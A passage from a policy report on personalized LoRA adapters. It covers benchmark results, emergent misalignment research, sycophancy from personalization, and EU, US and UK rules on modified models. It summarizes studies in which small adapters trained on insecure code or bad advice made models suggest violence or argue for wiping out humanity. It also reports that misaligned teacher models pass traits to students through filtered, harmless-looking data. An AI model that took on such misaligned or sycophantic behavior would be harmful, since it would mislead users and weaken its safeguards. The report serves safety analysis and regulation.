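Tan and colleagues also tested their methods on the users least like those in the training data. The results don't support Augenstein and colleagues' expectation that such users would need a separate training run. Generated adapters reached 62.4 percent at sorting news, compared with 55.8 percent for separately trained ones, and also did better at tagging movies and identifying citations. Putting the full history in the prompt worked better still on news, at 65.5 percent.

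Two other studies show how much the answer varies. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, proposed learned prefixes in place of personal adapters, with 130 times fewer numbers per user. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, built a system called LINEUP, which trains eight numbers per user and shares everything else. Most of their tasks had about 100 test users. All three groups measured how accurately a model predicts the tags a person gives to movies:

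| Study | Base model | Shared adapter | Retrieved history in prompt | Adapter trained per user | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 35.1% | 39.1% | 44.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5% | 59.8% | 67.9% | 75.1% |
| Sui and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |

Personal adapters beat shared ones by between half a point and 15 points on nominally the same task. The studies used different base models and training procedures, so the rows aren't directly comparable. In all three studies, the group's own method did better on this task than separate adapters trained on each user's data, though each group had an interest in showing this.

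Movie tags also suit personalization well, because people use them in their own ways. On scholarly titles, Cao and colleagues' personal adapter scored 50.2 on ROUGE-1, slightly below the shared adapter's 51.2.

Writing style may be harder to capture than the benchmarks suggest. When Chakravorty tested his rank-8 adapters on 73 new paragraphs, they removed signs of machine writing but recovered little of his personal style. A program trained to tell his paragraphs from machine paraphrases gave the rewritten text a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being his, close to chance. Other measures, such as sentence length and punctuation, hardly moved toward his habits. Results were similar for base models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The test covered only one author, so it can't show whether the method would work better for someone with a more distinctive style.

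### How much of a personal adapter is personal?

Sui and colleagues measured how much separately trained adapters have in common. They took 32 output directions, 0.8 percent of the total, from one group of users' adapters. Between 54 and 68 percent of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, lay along these directions, compared with under 1 percent for 32 random directions. Much of what a company stores in each user's adapter therefore duplicates what it stores for everyone else.

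LINEUP stores this common part once, in a bank of 32 shared rank-4 modules. For each question, it chooses and mixes four modules based on the question and the person's history. The eight personal numbers then make a small correction. These eight numbers take the place of the roughly 4.2 million in an ordinary private adapter, and LINEUP still had the best average score on all six tasks.

Adding the eight numbers to the shared bank raised the score on movie tags only from 63.4 to 64.5 percent. When the system drew its candidate modules at random instead of using the user's history, the score fell to 49.7 percent. Most of the personalization therefore came from choosing among shared modules, which requires the user's history but no training on it.

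### What a size limit restrains

A limit on adapter size is most reliable at restricting how many new facts the adapter can store. It also slows supervised training on tens of millions of tokens, such as teaching a model a new professional field from a large library. Even in these cases, an operator can often get around the limit by putting the facts in the prompt.

Limits on adapter size would do little to restrict reinforcement learning. A rule that exempted adapters up to rank 8 would allow the rank-1 adapters that matched full fine-tuning and the 13-number adapter. A limit of 1 million numbers would forbid an ordinary rank-1 adapter on every matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model, even one trained only to sort Alice's news, but allow the 26-byte file that improved a model's scores in competition math.

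Neither limit would restrict most personalization, because one person's records are small and the useful changes are largely the same for many people. A limit only on what a company stores for each user would also leave out most of the system. Sui and colleagues calculate that LINEUP needs about 151 megabytes in total for 1,024 users. The personal numbers take up 16 kilobytes of that, and the rest is a shared part that influences everyone's answers.

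## Can a small adapter change a model's values or safety behavior?

A small adapter can make a model behave badly on subjects its training data didn't cover. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to harmful answers on many topics. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code, with no comment about the code's flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, on questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

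*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational. So the flawed code can't be the whole explanation, and the cause is still disputed. Some researchers think the training strengthens a general "misaligned persona" already present in the model, since someone who hands over unsafe code without a warning may be careless or malicious in other ways too. Others attribute the effect more to the training process itself.

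### How researchers score it

Most studies use Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions or a longer list based on them. Researchers sample many answers to each question, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish from a model that training has simply damaged.

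Because eight questions make a narrow test, Domingues and colleagues built one with 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They trained a rank-32 adapter for each of eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, 104 adapters in all. They then measured how much worse each adapter made its model, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

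The eight questions gave a good idea of how much a model had changed overall but sometimes missed a particular kind of change. Averaged over the eight models, the adapters trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero on these questions, although their discrimination score worsened by 0.18. A rate near zero therefore doesn't show that a model's behavior is unchanged.

### Adapters of rank 1

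In 2025, Turner et al. and Soligo et al. each produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. Turner et al. also released datasets of bad medical, risky financial and dangerous extreme-sports advice, which produce emergent misalignment more effectively than insecure code in many models.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training began. A rank-32 adapter applied to many more of the model's matrices gave similar results.

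Rao and colleagues then tried to repair the model by training it on safe answers to the same questions. About 40 examples seemed to be enough, and the repaired model seemed to resist a second round of risky data. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky data could misalign the repaired model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment exists but is more fragile than earlier papers suggested. An operator who repairs a bad adapter this way shouldn't assume that the repair will survive the next training run.

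### Does a lower rank make it weaker?

The most direct comparison of ranks suggests the opposite. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (July 2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained one copy of the model with a rank-32 LoRA on all its linear layers and fully fine-tuned another, each for one pass over the same examples in the same format. They then sampled 100 answers to each of the eight questions, none of which mentions code.

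After LoRA training on insecure code, 3.4 percent of all answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. For the version of the model without instruction training, the rates were 1.8 percent and 0.1 percent. LoRA training on secure code produced almost no misaligned answers, 3.3 percentage points fewer than on insecure code, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 6.3 points.

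These effects are small, but the contrast appeared again when Drake and Eberstadt repeated the training with four other random seeds. They also tried full fine-tuning at several learning rates and for up to three passes through the data, and misalignment among coherent prose answers never exceeded 1.6 percent. Poor training settings therefore probably don't explain the low rate.

Next they varied the rank:

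| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure code on programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

With the rank-1 adapter, the model gave about 83 misaligned answers out of 800, and with the rank-64 adapter it gave about 10. Models with higher-rank adapters more often answered ordinary questions with code, which could have artificially lowered the misalignment rate. The third column excludes those answers, and the rate still falls with each increase in rank.

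But each row comes from a single training run. The rank-32 adapter scored 5.1 percent here and 3.4 percent in the main comparison, so the order of neighboring rows could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the drop from rank 1 to rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt also trained and tested in a plain text format. A rank-32 adapter gave 4.8 percent misaligned answers in that format and 2.1 percent in the chat format that users normally see.

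### The shortcut explanation

Drake and Eberstadt think that training a low-rank adapter on insecure code strengthens a malicious character the base model can already imitate. Such a character would sometimes write insecure code, so strengthening it slightly improves the model's predictions of that code, but it also changes the model's answers to everything else. A rank-1 adapter learns this way because it has too little capacity to learn the specific coding habit. A larger adapter, or full fine-tuning, has room to learn the habit separately.

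To test this, they found the character's direction in the model's activations by subtracting activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers, as for an untrained steering vector. They used cosine similarity to measure whether training had moved the model in that direction. The rank-1 adapter scored 0.17, the rank-32 adapter 0.11 and the rank-64 adapter 0.05. Full fine-tuning scored −0.10, so it had moved the model slightly away from the misaligned character.

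To test whether the direction causes misaligned answers or only correlates with them, Drake and Eberstadt added it to the activations of a second model, which had the same pre-training but not the same fine-tuning. On average, 2.8 percent of that model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent when they added a random direction of the same length.

They also checked whether the shortcut helps with the training task. Pushing the untrained model toward the misaligned character lowered its prediction error on insecure code, as the explanation requires. But it also lowered the error on secure code about 70 percent as much, so only part of the effect is specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the push made almost no difference, which fits the idea that the shortcut was no longer necessary.

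Drake and Eberstadt's claim that larger adapters use their extra capacity to learn the narrow habit better has less support than the claim that low ranks strengthen the misaligned character. In the table, the rank-1 and rank-32 adapters both wrote insecure code 1.4 percent of the time, and only the rank-64 adapter stands out.

If the model learns a shortcut during training, changing the training data should remove it. In one run, the training prompts included added text that presented the insecure code as part of a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75 percent to zero, with the rank still at 32. Changing the prompts had at least as large an effect as doubling the rank.

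### How far the result extends

The pattern appears in only one model so far. In the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, training on insecure code produced misalignment rates of about 2 percent or less at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Rao and colleagues did misalign a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a rank-1 adapter, but they trained it on risky financial advice. Drake and Eberstadt also tested Google's Gemma-2-27B. After training, it wrote insecure code about twice as often, but its rate of misaligned answers rose only from 0.5 to 1.7 percent, which could be chance.

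Full fine-tuning is not a safe alternative either. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, about 22 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers to the eight questions were misaligned, as were about 24 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's. Fine-tuning on good medical advice gave about 1 percent. Their explanation is that bad advice is already close to general harmfulness, so the model needs no shortcut to reach it. They did not train adapters on the medical data, so they could not compare adapter ranks on it.

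The same kind of training can also have very different effects on different models. Full fine-tuning on insecure code barely affected Qwen2.5-32B, but another team had used it to misalign GPT-4o. Domingues and colleagues used rank 32 for every adapter, yet the average change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also became less capable, so part of its score may reflect wrong answers rather than a change in how it treats people.

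In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied the data and the training method instead of the rank. They made 12 harmful datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They trained LoRA adapters on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested every combination.

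Misalignment spread more easily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, an adapter trained on bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. A company testing an adapter should therefore include tests of its training tasks on unrelated topics. Askin and colleagues also found that training on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero. This is more encouraging than Rao and colleagues' results, although it doesn't show that the repaired models would stay aligned if trained on more bad data.

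### Harmful effects from harmless-looking data

Inspecting the training data would catch bad medical advice, but Askin and colleagues also found that a misaligned model can pass on its behavior through data that looks harmless. They misaligned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the teacher, and used it to train a fresh copy, the student, on harmless prompts. They compared three methods, and tested the students on advice and critique about medicine and sports:

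| Training method | Misaligned answers, general prompts | Misaligned answers, math prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Student learns from the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student learns the teacher's probability for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Student writes the answers and the teacher scores each word | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The teacher's own rate was 83.3 percent, and the original model's was 6.7 percent. For the first two methods on general prompts, another language model had removed the teacher's answers that looked misaligned. In the third method, the student never saw the teacher's writing. These rates are far above Drake and Eberstadt's partly because the test questions resembled the data that had misaligned the teacher.

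*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment, in which a model was trained on lists of numbers written by a misaligned teacher model. The trained model became misaligned even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists.

This could matter for per-user adapters because saved conversations contain the model's answers as well as the user's messages. If Alice's adapter starts giving bad answers and the company trains the next version on her recent chats, the old adapter could influence the new one even if a filter has removed every bad answer. Askin and colleagues didn't test repeated training of this kind, but their teacher and student began as the same model, as Alice's old and new adapters would.

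### What happens with ordinary users' data?

Researchers deliberately chose the harmful data that made each of the models described above misaligned. Most people's emails, reviews and chats contain nothing like 6,000 examples of concealed security flaws.

Narrow training by itself seems to do little harm. In control experiments for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second adapter on the same prompts with good answers, and these adapters showed almost no increase in bad behavior. But this result may not carry over to adapters trained on a personal record, which reveals someone's habits, opinions and tastes in a way that good answers to coding or medical questions don't.

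Some of the data that has produced emergent misalignment looks more like a user's history, which is full of facts and preferences. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which each example was innocuous by itself, including one that used facts that together implied a certain persona and another that used aesthetic preferences. But researchers designed those datasets to test for the effect, so they show that it can happen without openly harmful examples, not that it happens to ordinary users.

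Small adapters have also weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) summarizes earlier work showing that training for everyday purposes can have a similar effect. The eight questions might not reveal this, because none of them is a harmful request. Conversely, Rao and colleagues found that misaligned models showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests, so a company would need both kinds of test.

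Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, connect the loss of safeguards during LoRA training with the growing demand for personalized models. They propose adding a fixed module, computed from safety data and meant to preserve the original model's safeguards while a LoRA trains. They tested it on various fine-tuning tasks, so it might protect personal adapters, but the tests don't show how often personal adapters need such protection.

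### Does personalization make a model agree too much?

Ordinary users are more likely to encounter a model that tells them what they want to hear than one with emergent misalignment. The best measurements of this problem concern personal information in the prompt. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that called for correction or caution. They sent the messages to 14 models with and without a profile of the user. Placing a matching profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

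The profile's content was only part of the cause. Earlier conversations also raised the rate, even when they came from a different invented user, while a long stretch of impersonal text lowered it slightly. Any sign of a particular person may therefore make a model more agreeable.

Personalization doesn't always have this effect. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on advice, moral judgment and debate. Personal information made the models more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when their role was to give advice. In another role, it made them give up their position more often when the user objected. Both studies changed the prompt and not the model's parameters, so we can't assume their figures apply to adapters.

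Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring its answers. The rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the scoring instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they de-emphasized them. The researchers had picked values likely to raise the rate, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

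They also looked at three large collections in which people had chosen between a model's answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But the raters differed a great deal. For false claims about moral or personal matters, raters in one collection favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while those in another favored the less agreeable answer by 2 points.

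That variation is a reason to take extra care with per-user adapters. Training one shared model on everyone's choices averages over people who like agreement and people who prefer correction. If Bob always chooses the answer that agrees with him, an adapter trained only on his choices has nothing to balance that preference. This is an inference from how the training works, and the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

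Developers of personal adapters have raised similar concerns. Sui and colleagues warn that personalization may reproduce bias or manipulation in a user's history. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) adds that a system may amplify a preference it has inferred wrongly, and recommends keeping safety rules in force whatever the user's profile suggests. Both are warnings rather than measured results. The usual personalization scores would not show whether these problems occur, because they measure how well an adapter matches what the user would say or like, and an adapter that agreed with Bob's mistakes could score well.

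### What a rank limit would have allowed

A lower adapter rank has not reliably meant a smaller change in a model's behavior. In Drake and Eberstadt's comparison, a rule that exempted adapters up to rank 8 would have allowed the two adapters with the most misaligned answers and forbidden the one with the fewest. On their 14-billion-parameter model, the same rule would have made almost no difference to behavior. *SPQR* (2025), by contrast, trained adapters of ranks 4, 8 and 16 for image generators on harmless pictures and captions, and found that higher ranks weakened the models' safeguards more.

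In Drake and Eberstadt's results, the distance that training moved the model was also a poor guide to misalignment. Full fine-tuning shifted the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did, but produced far fewer misaligned answers. Rank alone leaves out the scaling factor α/r, which multiplies the adapter's update. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, this factor was 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapter.

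Where the adapter attaches may also matter. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B barely changed because only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which their adapters did not modify. A rule about rank would not distinguish this model from Ministral, which changed the most.

It also would not distinguish good data from bad. Each harmful adapter in that study had the same rank, parameter count and training prompts as its harmless control, and differed only in the answers it was trained to give.

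## How does existing law treat modified models and products that adapt?

None of the laws in this section bans self-modification, but legislators have had to decide when a changed product needs a new approval and who is responsible for the change. They have looked at how much computation the change took, whether it gives the product a new purpose, whether the maker described it in advance, and what the changed object was made to do. None of these tests uses an adapter's rank or size.

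### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning whole products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its most detailed rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before releasing it, to check that it meets requirements such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

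Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system is then treated as new and needs a new assessment. If a customer made the change, the customer becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), examines Article 3(23) in detail.

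Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether an unmerged adapter changes the model, because the definition covers the whole system and depends on the effect of the change. Merging the adapter makes no difference either, since the system's answers stay the same. Changes outside the model can also count. CERRE lists new system prompts, replaced safety filters and weaker human oversight alongside fine-tuning as changes that may alter a system's risks.

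Most per-user adapters don't raise this question, because a program that writes emails in Alice's style is not high-risk. It could become high-risk if Alice worked in a personnel department. Hacker and Holweg write in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that uses ChatGPT for initial screening of even a few candidates immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. CERRE is less sure about milder uses, such as asking a general assistant to summarize résumés while staff rank the candidates by hand.

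An adapter could make this line even harder to draw. If the company trains one on Alice's chats, the assistant may get better at comparing candidates without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. CERRE asks the European Commission for guidance on systems that drift into high-risk use through the everyday actions of staff. It also points out that a general assistant has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare the drifted one with.

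### Changes the provider planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance, had it assessed and recorded it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

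A provider could use this exception for adapters that do not exist yet by documenting how it will train each customer's adapter, which data it will use and which tests every adapter must pass. Some adapters come from a separate training program, so one could argue that the system itself doesn't "continue to learn". That argument probably matters little, because the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider foresaw.

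A provider can fix the training procedure in advance, but performance is harder because nobody can yet calculate from the size of an adapter how the adapted language model will behave. To keep performance within documented limits, the provider would have to test the adapters it makes and reject those that fail.

Providers also decide how much to include in the first assessment, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A broad description of future adapters would spare the provider and its customers many later assessments. But the assessor would have to judge much more at the start, including adapters trained on data that no one has collected yet.

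### A recruitment system with an adapter for each employer

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. It then describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open. Each has a close equivalent in a system that gives every employer its own adapter:

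| Change in CERRE's example | Equivalent with adapters | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its advertised jobs | An adapter trained on hiring shop assistants also ranks managers | The purpose is broader but is still recruitment |
| The retailer retrains on the last twelve months of applications | The vendor retrains the employer's adapter every year | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
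| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | The employer turns its adapter's strength up or down | The risk may change without any training |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | The vendor attaches the old adapters to a new base model | Results may change for every employer at once |

Yearly retraining is the case closest to ordinary personalization. Suppose the system ranks applicants, the employer hires mostly from the top of the list, and the vendor trains the next adapter on those hires. A small bias in the first adapter could grow each year, even if no single update looks large. CERRE suggests that regulators might periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but should weigh this against the extra work for companies. The draft treaty on superintelligence has no comparable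 clause for successive training runs.

For per-user adapters, such a check would track each employer's adapter separately over time. It would not need to add up the adapters of unrelated employers, because no two of them affect the same applicant's ranking.

CERRE also recommends normally leaving routine updates outside the rule, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Its series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow rule, although the paper states that its views are the author's own. The recommendation is reasonable for updates that companies test, but the example of yearly retraining shows why an update shouldn't be exempt just because it is routine.

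The last row of the table shows a risk in writing a rule about adapters alone. A and B were fitted to one set of base weights. With a new base they may work badly or do something else entirely, but an inspector who compared the adapter files would find no change.

### When the EU rules apply

Companies don't yet have official guidance on any of this. *Article 96*, in the version on the AI Act Service Desk, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline for them, though it sets an August 2027 deadline for another set of guidelines. In June 2026, CERRE still described the substantial modification guidelines as forthcoming.

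Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did so in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

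Apart from special rules for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500 adds that this is judged separately for each type and model of system. A vendor that releases an adapter-making recruitment system in 2026 could therefore argue that an adapter made in 2028 is a product of the original design rather than a change to it. That argument would be weaker if the vendor had changed how the system makes adapters.

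### The one-third guideline

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. They require a provider to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models have extra safety duties. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model might also become a provider, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

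For adapters, there is a simple way to see how high this threshold is. Training a base model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while training a small adapter on a frozen base takes about 4. If the base model has P parameters and its developer trained it on D tokens, one third of the original computation is

⅓ × 6PD = 2PD

Training an adapter on T tokens takes about 4PT operations, and it reaches the threshold when T is half of D, whatever the size of the model. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, Alice would need 7.5 trillion tokens of personal records to reach the threshold. A generous estimate of her records is 1 million tokens, and training on them would take one 7.5-millionth of the threshold compute.

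A company with 7.5 million such users would reach the threshold if their adapters counted as one modification, but the more natural reading, as with the draft treaty, is that each adapter is a separate modification. The threshold also matters only to companies that adapt another developer's model, because the original developer is already a provider.

A company that exceeds the threshold must document its own changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. The European Commission says it chose a high threshold so that most developers can build on existing models without these obligations. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guideline, but the guideline is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

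The threshold would be a very weak safeguard against harmful behavior. Drake and Eberstadt misaligned a model with 6,000 examples of insecure code, which took far less than a third of the computation used to train it. The threshold also rises with the computation used to train the base model, whereas Morris and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen family could be changed by training fewer parameters. As base models grew, a developer could therefore use more computation to train an adapter without reaching the threshold, even as effective adapters became smaller.

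### Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test

Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customizing a model from low to high. Prompts are lowest, followed by settings such as the randomness of answers, retrieval of outside documents, and custom chatbots that combine prompts with retrieval. They count LoRA and other adapters as fine-tuning, which ranks above all of these. Only distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, ranks higher.

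They do not infer a modification's legal status from its place on this list. They argue that neither the size of the dataset nor the number of changed parameters can show that a modification is insubstantial, because a small fine-tune can cause emergent misalignment. They considered requiring every company to prove by testing that its fine-tune had not made the model riskier, but thought this would be too heavy a burden for many smaller firms.

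Their compromise keeps the one-third threshold and adds a "consequence scan", in which the company considers what could go wrong because of the modification. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that rates possible failures by severity, frequency and how easy they are to notice. A company becomes a provider if it exceeds the threshold or if the scan reveals a major risk, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary.

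Carefully selected industrial data, unlike hate speech, would usually pass the scan. Hacker and Holweg also discuss a model that is fine-tuned on news reports and then generates a false accusation of a crime against a law professor. They consider this fine-tune substantial because anyone scanning the data could have foreseen false claims about real people.

That example is a problem for personal adapters because Alice's emails are also full of real people, so a strict scan might flag nearly every adapter trained on private messages. But only Alice sees her adapter's answers, so a false statement about her neighbor does less damage there than one shown to the public. A sensible scan would have to consider who sees the answers as well as the data.

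A more basic weakness is that the scan works best when the danger is visible in the data, so it would probably miss both emergent misalignment and the influence of harmless-looking answers written by a misaligned model. Hacker and Holweg's reason for rejecting a pure compute threshold is therefore also a reason to test the finished adapter.

Courts might not accept Hacker and Holweg's test at all. Article 25 of the Act covers modifications of high-risk systems, and they extend it to general-purpose models by analogy, relying on Recital 109, which mentions duties for those who fine-tune a model. They argue that without this extension, a company could train a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result, because the original developer did not make the change and a chatbot is not a high-risk system.

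They also give a practical reason to keep the base model available. If an adapted model produces something unlawful, an investigator can give the original the same request. If the original responds properly, the fault probably lies in the customization. Unmerged adapters make this comparison easy because a company could detach any user's adapter and run the test. The result could matter in court even if the AI Act doesn't apply. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability law.

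### Medical devices that change for one patient

American medical device law has gone furthest in letting regulators approve changes in advance. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. In its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

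The FDA also asks whether a change will be "global", meaning the same on all devices, or "local", meaning different between devices, for example to suit one hospital or one patient. If a program that warns people of irregular heartbeats is retrained on data from more patients and everyone gets the same update, the change is global. Training an adapter for it on Alice's own heart recordings is a local change. None of the other laws discussed here describes per-user adapters so closely.

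A local change must be in the plan like any other, and the manufacturer must follow the agreed protocol. The FDA in effect approves a method, so the plan can cover a million adapters whose weights are not yet known.

Testing a local change is harder than testing a global update because there is less data. If Alice has 50 heart recordings that the manufacturer did not use in training, and her adapter classifies all 50 correctly, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident only that the adapter's error rate is below about 6 percent. The manufacturer can test a global update on thousands of patients, but those results might not hold for Alice's version.

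A planned change can also cause harm outside the device. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, which advise on anesthesia and monitor for complications afterwards. The first vendor improves its model under a plan declared in advance. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the other two systems may work worse even though they haven't changed. An adapter fitted to one hospital could have the same effect, and a plan that covers only the adapted device would not address it.

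### California's two ways of counting fine-tuning

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting a model's training into stages.

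The law is less clear about changes made in parallel. Training all 100 million adapters in the earlier example would account for only about 3 percent of the threshold, so it could matter only for a base model already very close to it. Even then, a developer could argue that no single model had received all that training. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report before releasing a "substantially modified" frontier model, but it doesn't define the phrase. An adapter for one user seems unlikely to qualify, although a new feature that makes adapters for everyone might.

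The European Commission considered adding the computation used to modify a model to the computation used to train it. Hacker and Holweg report that its consultation paper would have made a company a provider if its modification first pushed the total over 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risks.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered modified copies in more detail. If someone fine-tuned a copy of a covered model with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the copy was a "derivative" of the original. More extensive and expensive fine-tuning produced a new covered model with its own developer. Alice's adapter uses about a billionth of that amount, so it would have created a derivative. Copies combined with other software were also derivatives, so no one could have avoided the definition by keeping the adapter in a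 separate file.

SB 1047 would have required the developer of the original model to consider the harm that derivatives might cause. This would have made the company best able to study the base model responsible for small changes, though that company may know nothing about the data someone else uses to train an adapter. Under the EU's one-third guideline, by contrast, a small modification does not create a new provider.

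### Files made to generate abuse imagery

Under the laws discussed so far, an adapter matters because of its effect on a model or product. The British government took another approach in the Crime and Policing Bill. As introduced in February 2025, the bill created an offense of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison.

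The definition of a generator covered anything, including electronic information, made or adapted for creating such images or helping to create them. An adapter file fits this definition even without a base model attached, because it is electronic information that helps a model produce the images. Its rank and the amount of computation used to make it don't matter. An ordinary image model that someone could misuse would fall outside the definition if nobody had made or adapted it for that purpose.

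The EU's new ban works differently. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act will prohibit AI systems that generate such material or nonconsensual intimate images of people from December 2026. The European Parliament and Council write in the regulation's preamble that providers may not supply a system intended for this, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such images.

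An adapter on a file-sharing site may not count as an AI system, because a system needs other parts, such as a base model and a user interface. The person who combines them and uses the result to make the images breaks the ban, but it is less clear whether someone who only uploaded the adapter does. Other criminal laws may well cover the uploader, and the preamble leaves those laws in place.

Under the preamble, safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Downloading a small adapter and attaching it to an open model takes a few minutes, but it changes how the model works. If courts consider that a significant modification, developers of open models would not have to prepare for it, even though it is one of the easiest ways around a safeguard.

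### How the tests treat three adapters

The tests can be compared by applying them to an adapter that imitates Alice's writing, one that ranks applicants for a single employer, and one that somebody trained to generate abuse images:

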